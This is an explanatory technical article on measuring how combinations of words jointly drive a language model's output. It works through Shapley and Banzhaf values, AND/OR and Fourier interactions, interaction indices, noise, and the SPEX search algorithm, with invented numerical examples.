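# How Combinations of Words Drive a Language Model's Answer: High-Order Interactions, Their Detection, and Brittle Reasoning on Dilemmas

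## What does it mean for a combination of words to drive an answer?

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Feature attribution is the branch of research that tries to measure how much particular parts of the prompt contributed to those probabilities. Most of the widely used methods give each word its own number. This works when the words contribute separately, but often they don't. For example, "not bad" is mild praise, although neither "not" nor "bad" is a word of praise. An interaction is an effect that a group of words has together and that can't be reproduced by adding up the words' separate effects.

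Interactions matter most to someone who wants to know why a model got something wrong. If a group of words caused the error, a list that ranks words one at a time may mislead the reader about the cause. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that a model's explanation of its own answer is also model output, with the same weaknesses as the answer. Attribution instead relies on an experiment, in which the experimenter alters the prompt, runs the model again and records how the output changes. The method therefore also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden from outsiders.

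### From a prompt to a number

To run the experiment, the experimenter first divides the prompt into features, the units that can be kept or removed. These are usually words, but they can also be tokens (the word fragments that language models process), whole sentences or, for a model that reads pictures, patches of an image. Each position counts separately, so a word that occurs twice makes two features. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose tool *CafGa* lets users draw the boundaries themselves, object to single words as the default because they require a lot of computation on a long text and miss meaning that spans several words. These objections are fair, and treating "not bad" as one feature leaves no interaction between its words to find. But grouping only helps someone who already knows which words belong together, and words that act jointly may not be adjacent.

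Removing a feature, here a word, normally means masking it, or replacing it with a neutral placeholder. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If the middle two words are masked, the model receives "The sequel ____ ____ the original". Each of the six words can be kept or masked, so there are 2⁶ = 64 versions of the sentence, and the experimenter can run the model on any of them.

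The value function turns each run into a single number, and its form depends on the task. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the model's raw score for "positive" before conversion into a probability. When the model writes free text, they measure how likely it is to produce its original answer from the masked prompt. For a true-or-false question, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from the log-probability of "True". If the model gives "True" a probability of 90% and "False" 10%, the value is about 2.2. An even split gives 0, and a negative value means that "False" is more likely.

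What it means for a word to be absent is a judgment call. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common choices: putting a fixed reference in the gap, as masking with a placeholder does; averaging the model's output over many replacements drawn from other data; or averaging only over replacements that are plausible given the remaining words. These can differ a lot. In "Her acting ____ fails to impress", the word "never" is a very plausible filler, so the last choice would partly put back the word that the experimenter meant to remove. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that anyone who publishes scores should also state the assumptions.

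A marginal attribution method then condenses these numbers into one score per feature. Three such methods are common in this field. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Banzhaf value was originally a measure of voting power. LIME fits a simple additive formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the input and uses the formula's coefficients as scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) fits 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, into one framework. All of them simulate removing features, but they differ in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they try to explain, and how they summarize each feature's influence.

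### "Never fails", worked through

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. The model scores it as positive. Masking "never" turns the score negative, as it should, since acting that fails to impress is bad acting. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how a marginal method handles a case like this. Every word except "never" and "fails" stays in place throughout.

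| Words kept | What the model reads | Score for positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Her acting ____ ____ to impress | 0 |
| "never" only | Her acting never ____ to impress | −1 |
| "fails" only | Her acting ____ fails to impress | −2 |
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | +3 |

Each word on its own lowers the score. If their effects simply added up, the full sentence would score −1 − 2 = −3. It actually scores +3, which is 6 more than the separate effects predict. This difference is the interaction. It equals the score with both words, minus the score with each word alone, plus the score with neither: 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 6.

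Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in winnings when they join. That change depends on who has already joined, so a member's Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Here the members are words and the winnings are the score. Two words can join in only two orders. If "never" comes first, it takes the score from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1. If it comes after "fails", it takes the score from −2 to +3, a contribution of +5. The average is +2. For "fails", the two contributions are −2 and +4, and the average is +1.

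The Shapley value splits the interaction of 6 equally between the two words and adds each share to the word's own effect, which gives −1 + 3 = 2 and −2 + 3 = 1. So both words get positive scores, although each is negative alone. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern in their real example, where marginal methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails".

The calculation is correct. The scores add up to +3, exactly the difference between the full sentence and the one with both words masked, and "never" does help in this sentence, since masking it causes a 5-point drop. But a reader who sees a score of +1 for "fails" will naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the model treats "fails" as a mildly favorable word.

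The two Shapley values alone don't show whether the words interact. Suppose that in another model "never" alone scored +2, "fails" alone scored +1 and both together scored +3. That model simply adds the words' scores, with no interaction, but its Shapley values are also +2 and +1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that individual Shapley values cannot be used to assess synergies or redundancies between features. Averaging hides the interaction. In the original model, "never" contributed −1 when it was added first and +5 when it was added second, and the difference, 6, is the interaction. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) builds a detection method on this observation, keeping a feature's contributions separate according to which member of a pair was added first.

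Switching to another marginal method does not help. With two words, the Banzhaf value is the same as the Shapley value. A LIME-style fit that weights all four versions of the sentence equally also gives +2 and +1, plus a constant of −1.5, and misses each of the four scores by exactly 1.5. (LIME proper gives more weight to versions close to the original, which redistributes the errors without removing them.) No additive formula can do better here under equal weighting, because a formula with one number per word cannot represent an effect that depends on both words together.

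### Order, synergy and redundancy

An interaction's order is the number of features in it. The interaction between "never" and "fails" has order two. An interaction of order three is what remains of the joint effect of three words after subtracting the effects of the single words and the interactions of the three pairs. "High-order" here means order three or more.

Synergy is a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, where "larger" means further in the direction the group moves the score. "Never fails" raises the score by 3 while the separate effects sum to −3, so the pair is synergistic. Two words that each lower a score by 1 and together lower it by 5 are also synergistic, although their interaction is negative (−3). Redundancy is a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects because the features can stand in for one another. If "superb" and "wonderful" each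 raise a review's score by 2, and together also raise it by 2, then either word adds nothing once the other is present, and the interaction is −2.

Kang and colleagues found both positive and negative interactions when they gave a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball to a model that answers questions about images. The dog and the ball together contributed much more to the answer "A dog playing with a basketball" than the sum of their separate contributions. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions with one another. The researchers interpreted this as redundancy, since one part already provides much of the evidence that there is a dog.

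That reading is plausible for the dog, but a negative interaction alone does not establish redundancy. Suppose "good" alone scores +2, "not" alone scores 0 and "not good" scores 0. The interaction is −2, the same as for "superb" and "wonderful", but here "not" switches "good" off rather than duplicating it. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls a feature that is switched off this way "gated" and shows that pairwise interaction values cannot separate gating from redundancy. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two, while labels that compared a feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of everything else were right about three times in four.

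Oh also labels a feature "reversed" when its effect changes direction in context. Both words of "never fails" fit this label, since "never" goes from −1 alone to +5 in context and "fails" goes from −2 to +4. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP scores, Oh found that between 45% and 57% acted in different ways, which suggests that the problem is common. However, Oh worked with models of tabular data such as insurance records, so these figures are weak evidence about language models.

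"Synergy" also has a second technical meaning. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that AI researchers use the word for several different ideas, and they argue for a definition from information theory. On that definition, synergy is information about a target that two sources provide only jointly, as opposed to information that one source alone provides or that both share. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give the example of a calculation in which one step yields 3x, the next yields 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y, which neither step determines alone. By the standard applied to "never fails", this example contains no interaction, because the answer is a sum. The information-theoretic quantity describes how variables relate across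 many cases and cannot be negative, whereas an interaction in the attribution sense describes one model's output on one prompt and can have either sign. Subtracting the separate contributions from the joint one does not isolate information-theoretic synergy either. In the decomposition used in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024), that subtraction gives synergy minus redundancy, so a result of zero may mean that neither is present or that the two cancel out.

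In real prompts, the word with the highest score can be one that the answer hardly depends on. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a trolley problem altered to remove the dilemma, and the model answered wrongly. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP identified "trolley" as the main cause of the wrong answer, but that replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect.

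## How is the joint effect of several words measured?

Measuring the interaction in "never fails" took four runs of the model and a little arithmetic. Larger groups are harder because a group of four words also contains four single words, six pairs and four triples, each of which may have its own effect. Researchers usually handle this by writing the value function as a sum of simple terms, one for each possible group of words. In one version, the terms are AND interactions, which count only when every word in the group is present. The other version uses Fourier coefficients, which are added or subtracted depending on whether the number of the group's words present is odd or even. Both versions reproduce the same scores exactly, and formulas convert one into the other. But the same behavior can look simple in one and complicated in the other, and noise affects them differently.

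### AND interactions

Write v(T) for the score when the experimenter keeps the words in T and masks all others. The AND interaction of a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of words in S. The subsets include S itself and the empty group. For three words a, b and c, the formula gives

I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none).

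The signs alternate because the score of any masked version must equal the sum of the AND interactions whose words are all present. I(none) must therefore equal v(none), I(a) for a single word must equal v(a) − v(none), and so on for larger groups. "Never fails" has AND interactions of 0 for the empty group, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +6 for the pair, which add up to the full score of +3. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) reports a proof that no other measure meets this requirement for every mask. The AND interaction is also called the Möbius coefficient, or the Harsanyi dividend after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in a theory of bargaining.

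*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a joint effect with the idiom "It is raining cats and dogs!" The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together push a model toward the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes that effect.

The formula can fit any list of scores, including random numbers, because a prompt of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions and also 2ⁿ AND interactions. Exact reconstruction is therefore not strong evidence that a model works by such groups. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) also require that only a few interactions be large and that the large ones recur across inputs of the same category.

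### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier coefficient of a group S is

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(T), summed over every subset T of all n words,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of words from S that are present in T. In other words, the experimenter adds the scores of all versions that keep an even number of the words in S, subtracts the scores of those that keep an odd number, and divides by the number of versions. The same signs turn the coefficients back into scores: v(T) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(S), summed over every group S.

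For "never fails", the coefficients are 0 for the empty group, −1 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and +1.5 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is the largest because a double negative is close to a pure odd-even effect, in which one negative word lowers the score and a second raises it again. Dropping the pair's coefficient from the Fourier sum leaves the best additive formula from the earlier example, which is why that formula missed each of the four scores by 1.5, either above or below.

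An AND interaction uses only versions in which every word outside the group is masked. A Fourier coefficient uses all versions, so it reflects how the group behaves in many different contexts. The Banzhaf interaction index has this property too. To compute it, one takes the alternating sum for S against each possible selection of the other words and averages the results. Kang and colleagues derive the conversions:

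- Banzhaf interaction index of S = (−2)^|S| F(S).
- Shapley value of word i = −2 Σ F(S)/|S|, summed over the groups S that contain i and have an odd number of words.
- AND interaction of S = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over every group T that contains all of S.

For the pair "never fails", the Banzhaf interaction index is 4 × 1.5 = 6. For a single word, the index reduces to the Banzhaf value, −2F(S), which is 2 for "never" and 1 for "fails", as before. The Shapley value divides every AND interaction, of any order, equally among its words, as it does for "never fails".

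Testing these formulas on a small example before copying them helps catch wrong factors and signs. In a summary table, Kang and colleagues omit the factor −2 from the Shapley value, although their full derivation includes it. Butler and colleagues print the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(S) for groups of every size, which would give −3 for "never fails" instead of 6. The signs also assume that T lists the words present. If T lists the masked words instead, the coefficient of every odd-sized group changes sign.

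### All four words, or any one of them

Suppose a prompt has four relevant words and the score is 0 when the experimenter masks all of them. In one model, the four words together lower the score by 8 and any smaller group has no effect, as with the idiom. In another model, any one of the four words lowers the score by 8, and adding more has no further effect. A review that contains "boring", "dull", "tedious" and "disappointing" might work this way if one such word is enough to determine the verdict.

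| | All four needed | Any one will do |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no words | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one, two or three words | 0 | −8 |
| Score with all four words | −8 | −8 |
| Shapley value of each word | −2 | −2 |
| Banzhaf value of each word | −1 | −1 |
| AND interaction of all four words | −8 | +8 |
| Fourier coefficient of each single word and triple | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fourier coefficient of each pair and of all four words | −0.5 | +0.5 |
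| Fourier coefficient of the empty group | −0.5 | −7.5 |

In the Shapley calculation, if all four words are needed, the last word added causes the whole drop of 8, and if any one is enough, the first word added causes it. Each word comes last in a quarter of the orders and first in a quarter, so its average effect is −2 in both models. The Banzhaf value averages a word's effect over the eight possible selections of the other three words. In each model, the word has an effect for only one selection (all three others present, or none of them), so its Banzhaf value is −8/8 = −1.

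So marginal scores do not show whether all four words are needed or any one is enough. Masking a single word in the full prompt raises the score from −8 to 0 in the model where all four are needed, and changes nothing in the model where any one is enough. Treating the Shapley values as an additive formula gives −6, which is wrong in both cases. To repair a prompt such as the altered trolley problem, a person could change any single word in the first case but would have to change all of them in the second.

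The two models have identical Fourier coefficients for single words and triples, and opposite ones for pairs and for the group of four. The Shapley value uses only the coefficients for groups with an odd number of words, and the Banzhaf value uses only those for single words, so both values are the same for the two models. Every value function, not just these invented examples, has a counterpart in which adding words to a blank prompt has the effect that restoring them to a nearly complete prompt has in the original. The two functions have the same odd-order coefficients, and therefore the same Shapley and Banzhaf values.

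The four words together lower the score by 8, even though their AND interaction in the right-hand column is +8. In that model, every single word has an AND interaction of −8, every pair +8, every triple −8 and the group of four +8. With all words present, the sum is 4 × (−8) + 6 × 8 + 4 × (−8) + 8 = −8. The interactions at each order correct the overcounting at the order below, and the fourth-order interaction is the last correction. A large high-order AND interaction therefore doesn't prove that the model needs all of the words.

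A milder version of this occurs whenever evidence saturates, meaning that each further piece adds less than the one before. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives that, for a network that evaluates board positions, saturation produces high-order interactions if the explanation contains only AND terms.

### Adding OR interactions

One remedy is to allow a second kind of term. An OR interaction counts when at least one word in the group is present. Li and Zhang define it for any non-empty group as

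I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S,

where N∖T means all words of the prompt except those in T. Apart from the leading minus sign, this is the AND formula with "masked" and "present" exchanged. For the model in which any one word will do, it gives one OR interaction of −8 for the group of four and 0 for every other group. Fifteen AND interactions shrink to a single term with an obvious meaning.

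A model may contain both kinds of effect. Li and Zhang therefore split the value function into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and describe the first with AND interactions and the second with OR interactions. The score of any masked version is a constant plus the sum of the AND interactions whose words are all present and the OR interactions with at least one word present. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models.

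The split isn't unique. Chen and colleagues show this with a small logical function that includes "x₄ or x₅". One can write that part either as a single OR interaction or as x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ and x₅), which uses only AND terms. The whole function has four interactions in the first case and six in the second, and both lists reproduce every output. Li and Zhang choose the split with the smallest total of absolute interaction values, on the principle that the simplest explanation is best.

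In practice, that rule did not give consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran the optimization twice on the same language model (BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews) and the same sentences, changing only the starting values. Each run produced a list of the 100 strongest interactions, and the two lists shared only 21% of their entries. They propose looking for interactions shared by several models trained on the same task. This makes the lists more reproducible, but it is better suited to research on what models have in common than to debugging, where the interesting pattern may occur only in the model that failed.

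I think the formalism is still useful because it names the difference between needing every word in a group (AND) and needing any one of them (OR). But we shouldn't read a list of AND and OR interactions as a list of the rules the model uses. A safer way to find out which case applies to a particular group is to mask one word at a time in the full prompt, then mask the whole group and restore one word at a time.

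### One AND interaction looks like a hierarchy

The model in which all four words are needed has a single non-zero AND interaction. Its Fourier description has 16 non-zero coefficients, all of size 0.5. These include one for each single word, pair and triple, although none of these smaller groups changes the score by itself.

Multiplying out the AND term explains this. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, and let zᵢ be +1 if the word is masked and −1 if it is present. Then xᵢ = (1 − zᵢ)/2, and the AND of four words becomes

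x₁x₂x₃x₄ = (1/16)(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)(1 − z₄).

Expanding the brackets gives one term for each of the 16 subsets of the four words, with a weight of 1/16 or −1/16. Multiplying by −8 makes each weight 0.5 or −0.5. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that an AND of d inputs needs all 2^d Fourier coefficients.

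Butler and colleagues observed hierarchy in the Fourier coefficients of language models, meaning that large groups of words with large coefficients tend to have subgroups with large coefficients too. This tendency is a good basis for the faster search method they built on it. But a single AND interaction always produces a perfect hierarchy, so finding hierarchy does not show that the smaller groups have effects of their own, or that the model assembled a large pattern out of smaller ones.

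The Fourier description can also be the shorter one. Suppose a score is +1 when an even number of four words is present and −1 when the number is odd. Describing this score takes one Fourier coefficient but 16 AND interactions, whose sizes range from 1 for the empty group to 16 for all four words. Which description is shorter depends on the behavior. Erginbas and colleagues argue for AND terms when the function consists of local conjunctions. Idioms seem to fit that case, while double negation fits the Fourier description better.

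### Why interaction indices disagree

With 30 words there are 435 pairs but more than a billion possible groups, so many researchers compute scores only for groups up to some maximum size, often two. An effect that needs four words then has no score of its own, and interaction indices differ in whether and how they include it in the scores of smaller groups.

- The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value by fusing the group into a single member, letting all members join in random order and averaging the alternating sum at the moment the fused member joins. The scores across different orders don't add up to the total change in the model's output.
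- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, introduced, restores that sum. Below the maximum order it equals the AND interaction. At the maximum order it also receives an equal share of every larger AND interaction that contains the group.
- Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, chooses all scores together so that their sums predict the masked outputs as closely as possible. The fit gives more weight to versions with very few or very many words present, and it must be exact for the empty and the full prompt.
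- Faith-Banzhaf makes the same kind of fit with equal weight on every version. This is the same as deleting all Fourier coefficients above the maximum order and rewriting the rest in AND terms.

The Banzhaf interaction index, by contrast, averages over every context equally and ignores the maximum order. Applying the published formulas to the two four-word models, with a maximum order of two, gives these scores:

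| Index | Single word, all four needed | Pair, all four needed | Sum of all these scores | Pair, any one will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −2 | −2.67 | −24 | +2.67 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −1 | −2 | −16 | +2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −1.33 | −8 | +4 |
| Faith-Shap | +1.6 | −2.4 | −8 | +2.4 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | +2 | −2 | −4 | +2 |

All five indices give pairs negative scores when all four words are needed and positive scores when any one will do. So even a pairwise index can distinguish the two models, which no marginal score does. The sizes of the scores are less informative than their signs. When all four words are needed, a pair's score ranges from −1.33 to −2.67, although no pair has any effect without the other two words. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf also give each word a positive score, although no word has any effect alone. These positive scores improve the overall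 fit by offsetting the pair scores, which would otherwise predict too large a drop, but a reader who looks up one word's score will think the word is favorable.

The inventors of these indices disagree about which distortion is worse. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index amplifies effects, as in the total of −24 for a change of −8, and can give them the wrong sign. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor puts too much on the highest order and leaves too little information in the lower orders. Their example is a team of 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit as long as at least two people are present, and each pair loses 0.1 units through friction, so one would expect a pair score near −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, as if people worked better together. The two-person minimum hides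 the friction in the last two scores.

With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both mix larger groups of words into a pair's score. In the first four-word model, every pair's own AND interaction is 0, but Shapley-Taylor gives −1.33 and Faith-Shap gives −2.4. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) classes both as indices that use only the pair's own AND interaction, which is wrong at this maximum order. For Shapley-Taylor, the classification is correct when the maximum order is above two.

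Raising the maximum order to four removes much of the disagreement between the indices. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf then all give −8 to the group of four and 0 to everything else. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices still give each pair −2.67 and −2, respectively. A published interaction score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the index and the maximum order.

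### Why noise grows with order

All these calculations assume exact scores, but a commercial model may return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, and a particular pattern of gaps may happen to distort the score. Suppose each run returns the true score plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ.

The AND interaction of k words adds and subtracts 2^k scores. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add regardless of the signs, so the interaction's error has variance 2^k σ² and standard deviation 2^(k/2) σ. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* gives the same derivation. If σ is 0.5, the error is about 1 for a pair, 2 for a group of four and 16 for a group of ten. A true effect of 8 is therefore easy to detect at order four, where it is four times the error, but not at order ten, where it is half the error.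 This assumes independent errors, since an error that shifts every score by the same amount cancels out.

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that small amounts of noise in the input can lead to entirely different high-order interactions. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) note in *TN-SHAP-G* that the variance of sampling methods increases sharply at higher orders. To avoid repeated sampling, they fit a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the model's output on masked versions of one input, and calculate the indices from it. This calculation adds no randomness, but errors in the fit remain.

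A Fourier coefficient averages scores instead of adding them. With all 2ⁿ versions, its noise has a standard deviation of σ/2^(n/2), whatever the order of the group. For four words that is σ/4, which is 16 times smaller than the 4σ of the fourth-order AND interaction. The signal is also 16 times smaller (0.5 instead of 8), so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same.

The real advantage appears in longer prompts, and it comes from sharing. Suppose a prompt has 30 words and the experimenter can afford 4,096 runs. To measure one fourth-order AND interaction, they could run each of its 16 versions 256 times, which reduces the error to σ/4. But those runs reveal nothing about groups that include any of the other 26 words. If the experimenter instead masks words at random, noise contributes an error of σ/64 to each Fourier coefficient, or again σ/4 after conversion to a fourth-order Banzhaf interaction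 index. This time the same 4,096 runs serve every group in the prompt. Repetition also only helps if the errors vary between runs. If one of the 16 versions consistently confuses the model, running it 256 times preserves the mistake, whereas random masks spread such accidents over thousands of different versions. (Random masks bring a sampling error of their own, since the effects of other groups don't cancel perfectly. Fitting the important coefficients together reduces it.)

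Fourier terms are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different terms averages to zero over all masks. The average squared error of the predicted scores therefore equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, so when the predictions are accurate, the coefficients are too, and vice versa. AND terms, however, overlap. The term for "never" is active whenever the term for "never fails" is, so a fitting procedure can easily attribute part of one term's effect to the other.

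Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis for this reason. An earlier method from several of the same researchers, *Learning to Understand* (2024), searched for AND interactions directly and included a version for noisy data. Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise. They also found that regression on Fourier terms typically predicts a model's outputs better than the regressions behind Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which use AND terms. Erginbas and colleagues have since developed more efficient algorithms for finding AND interactions. However, their guarantees are for exact recovery and their experiments reconstruct networks from digital circuits and metabolism, so their work doesn't resolve the noise problem for language models.

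Calculating AND interactions from fitted Fourier coefficients again multiplies errors by up to 2^k, although the arithmetic is simple and Kang and colleagues describe the procedure as straightforward. For example, in the model where all four words are needed, a surrogate could get 15 of the 16 Fourier coefficients exactly right and miss only the one for the group of four. It would still account for 14/15, or 93%, of the variation in the scores across masks. But the conversion would give the group of four an AND interaction of 0 instead of −8, and each of the four triples −4 instead of 0. Someone who trusted the surrogate because of the 93% would wrongly conclude that three words are enough to lower the score.

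## How can the important combinations be found in a long prompt?

The altered trolley problem has 47 words, not counting the true-or-false question that follows it. Keeping or masking each word gives 2⁴⁷ versions, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Testing GPT-4o mini on all of them would take about 4,500 years at a thousand runs per second. There are far fewer small groups of words, but still 1,081 pairs, 16,215 triples and 178,365 groups of four.

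An experimenter can check all the small groups in a 47-word prompt by masking every possible set of up to four words and leaving the rest in place, which takes 195,709 runs. However, noise can hide real interactions. If each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in a fourth-order interaction has a standard deviation of 2. Chance alone would then push about 11 of the 178,365 groups of four beyond ±8, and a real effect of 8 would be hard to distinguish from these false positives. Longer prompts also require many more runs, since a 200-word prompt has 64.7 million groups of four.

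Interaction indices such as Faith-Shap also score every group up to the maximum order. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 features, which was also the largest input in the benchmark of shapiq, a software library for Shapley interactions. The exact limit depends on the order. In their tests, Kang and colleagues could compute scores for pairs with inputs of up to 63 features, for triples with up to 31 and for groups of four with up to 15.

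Searching longer prompts requires a shortcut, and each shortcut relies on an assumption about the interactions. The most common assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions are large. For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, Kang and colleagues' surrogates contained about 150 Fourier coefficients on average. The difficulty is finding these coefficients without knowing in advance which ones are large.

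### SPEX: mixing coefficients and separating them again

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, deliberately adds many Fourier coefficients together and then works out which one dominates each sum.

The search starts with a small, structured set of masks, which work like the settings of b switches. Each switch controls a random selection of about half the words, and flipping it hides the visible ones and restores the masked ones. Each of the 2^b possible settings gives one mask. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, and a Fourier transform turns the 2^b scores into 2^b numbers, called bins.

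Each bin contains the sum of many coefficients of the full prompt, an effect called aliasing. A group's bin depends on whether each switch controls an odd or even number of the group's words. Groups with the same odd-even pattern end up in the same bin, so these few masks cannot separate them.

"Her acting never fails to impress" is short enough to show this. Take the invented scores used earlier (0 with neither word, −1 with "never", −2 with "fails", +3 with both) and assume that the other four words make no difference. The sentence then has 64 Fourier coefficients, of which only three are not zero: −1 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and +1.5 for the pair. Let switch A control "Her", "never" and "impress", and switch B control "acting", "fails" and "impress". Starting from a fully masked sentence, the four settings give these scores:

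| Switches pressed | Words present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| A | Her, never, impress | −1 |
| B | acting, fails, impress | −2 |
| A and B | Her, acting, never, fails | +3 |

"Impress" is absent from the last row because both switches reverse it. The value of the bin for groups with an odd number of words under each switch is the sum of the scores for zero and two pressed switches, minus the scores for one pressed switch, all divided by four: (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5. Sixteen groups belong to this bin, including "impress" alone, "Her acting" and "never fails", so we can't tell from the 1.5 which of them is responsible.

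To find out, the experimenter repeats the four runs with one extra word reversed in every mask. This is called a shift. Reversing a word changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word, and no others. For example, if the bin goes from +1.5 to −1.5 when "never" is reversed but stays at +1.5 when "Her" is reversed, the dominant group contains "never" but not "Her".

Sometimes two large coefficients fall into the same bin. Suppose another sampling uses one switch for "Her", "never" and "to", and a second for "acting" and "to". Neither switch controls "fails", so "never" and "never fails" always share a bin. The table shows the bin from the original sampling and the shared bin from this one.

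| Extra word reversed | Original bin | Crowded bin | Crowded bin after subtracting "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Her | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| acting | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| never | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| fails | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| to | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| impress | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

In the original bin only the sign changes, and the two sign changes identify the pair "never fails". In the crowded bin the size also changes, from 0.5 to 2.5, so the bin must contain more than one coefficient. The coefficient of "never" is already known to be −1, because "never" has a bin to itself in the original sampling. Subtracting this coefficient, with the appropriate sign in each row, leaves the pattern for the pair alone.

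### What the error-correcting code adds

Reversing one word at a time takes as many shifts as there are words, but reversing several at once can take fewer. One scheme numbers the words in binary and uses one shift per digit, reversing every word that has a 1 in that digit. If a single word dominates the bin, the signs give its binary number, so six shifts are enough for 47 words. The scheme fails for larger groups because, for example, words 1 and 2 (binary 01 and 10) together produce the same signs as word 3 (binary 11).

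Kang and colleagues solve this with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed for digital communication. Normally the sender adds check digits to a message, and the receiver uses them to locate any digits that changed on the way. In SPEX, the decoder receives a "message" of all zeros, one for each word of the prompt, along with check digits derived from the signs in a bin. It then finds which zeros should have been ones, and their positions identify the words in the group.

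The code can correct up to t errors, and Kang and colleagues set t = 5. Each word in the group and each sign flipped by noise counts toward this limit, so the decoder can tolerate one flipped sign for a group of four words and none for a group of five. To make better use of the data, the decoder can also try again with its least certain signs reversed, which is called soft decoding.

For a prompt of 37 to 92 words, the code needs 35 shifts. This is only modestly fewer than the 47 single-word shifts the trolley prompt would need, but single-word shifts would offer no protection against misread signs. For prompts of 467 to 973 words, 50 shifts are enough, which is far fewer than one per word.

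The full procedure uses three independent sets of switches (C = 3), with eight switches in each (b = 8). It then goes through the following steps:

1. Try to decode every bin in all three samplings.
2. Accept a group only if it belongs in the bin where the decoder found it and its sign pattern closely matches the bin's values.
3. Estimate the group's coefficient by undoing the sign changes and averaging.
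4. Subtract the coefficient from the group's bin in each sampling, and try to decode those bins again.
5. Stop when no bin yields anything new.

This exchange of estimates between bins and coefficients is called message passing. Three samplings help because coefficients that collide in one usually separate in another. As a rough calculation, suppose 150 large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins. Each has about a 56% chance of a bin to itself in one sampling, and about a 91% chance in at least one of three. Subtraction then frees some of the rest. With b = 6 there are only 64 bins, and the 91% drops to 26%. (A coefficient doesn't strictly need its own bin, since a much smaller neighbor only blurs the signs.)

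### What SPEX costs and what it can miss

The number of runs is the number of samplings times the masks per sampling times the shifts, counting the unshifted version as one. For prompts of 37 to 92 words, this is 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648. For the trolley prompt, that covers about one in five billion of the possible masks. The number of runs rises slowly with prompt length, to 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 words, but quickly with b. With b = 4, the trolley prompt would take 1,728 runs, but each sampling would have only 16 bins.

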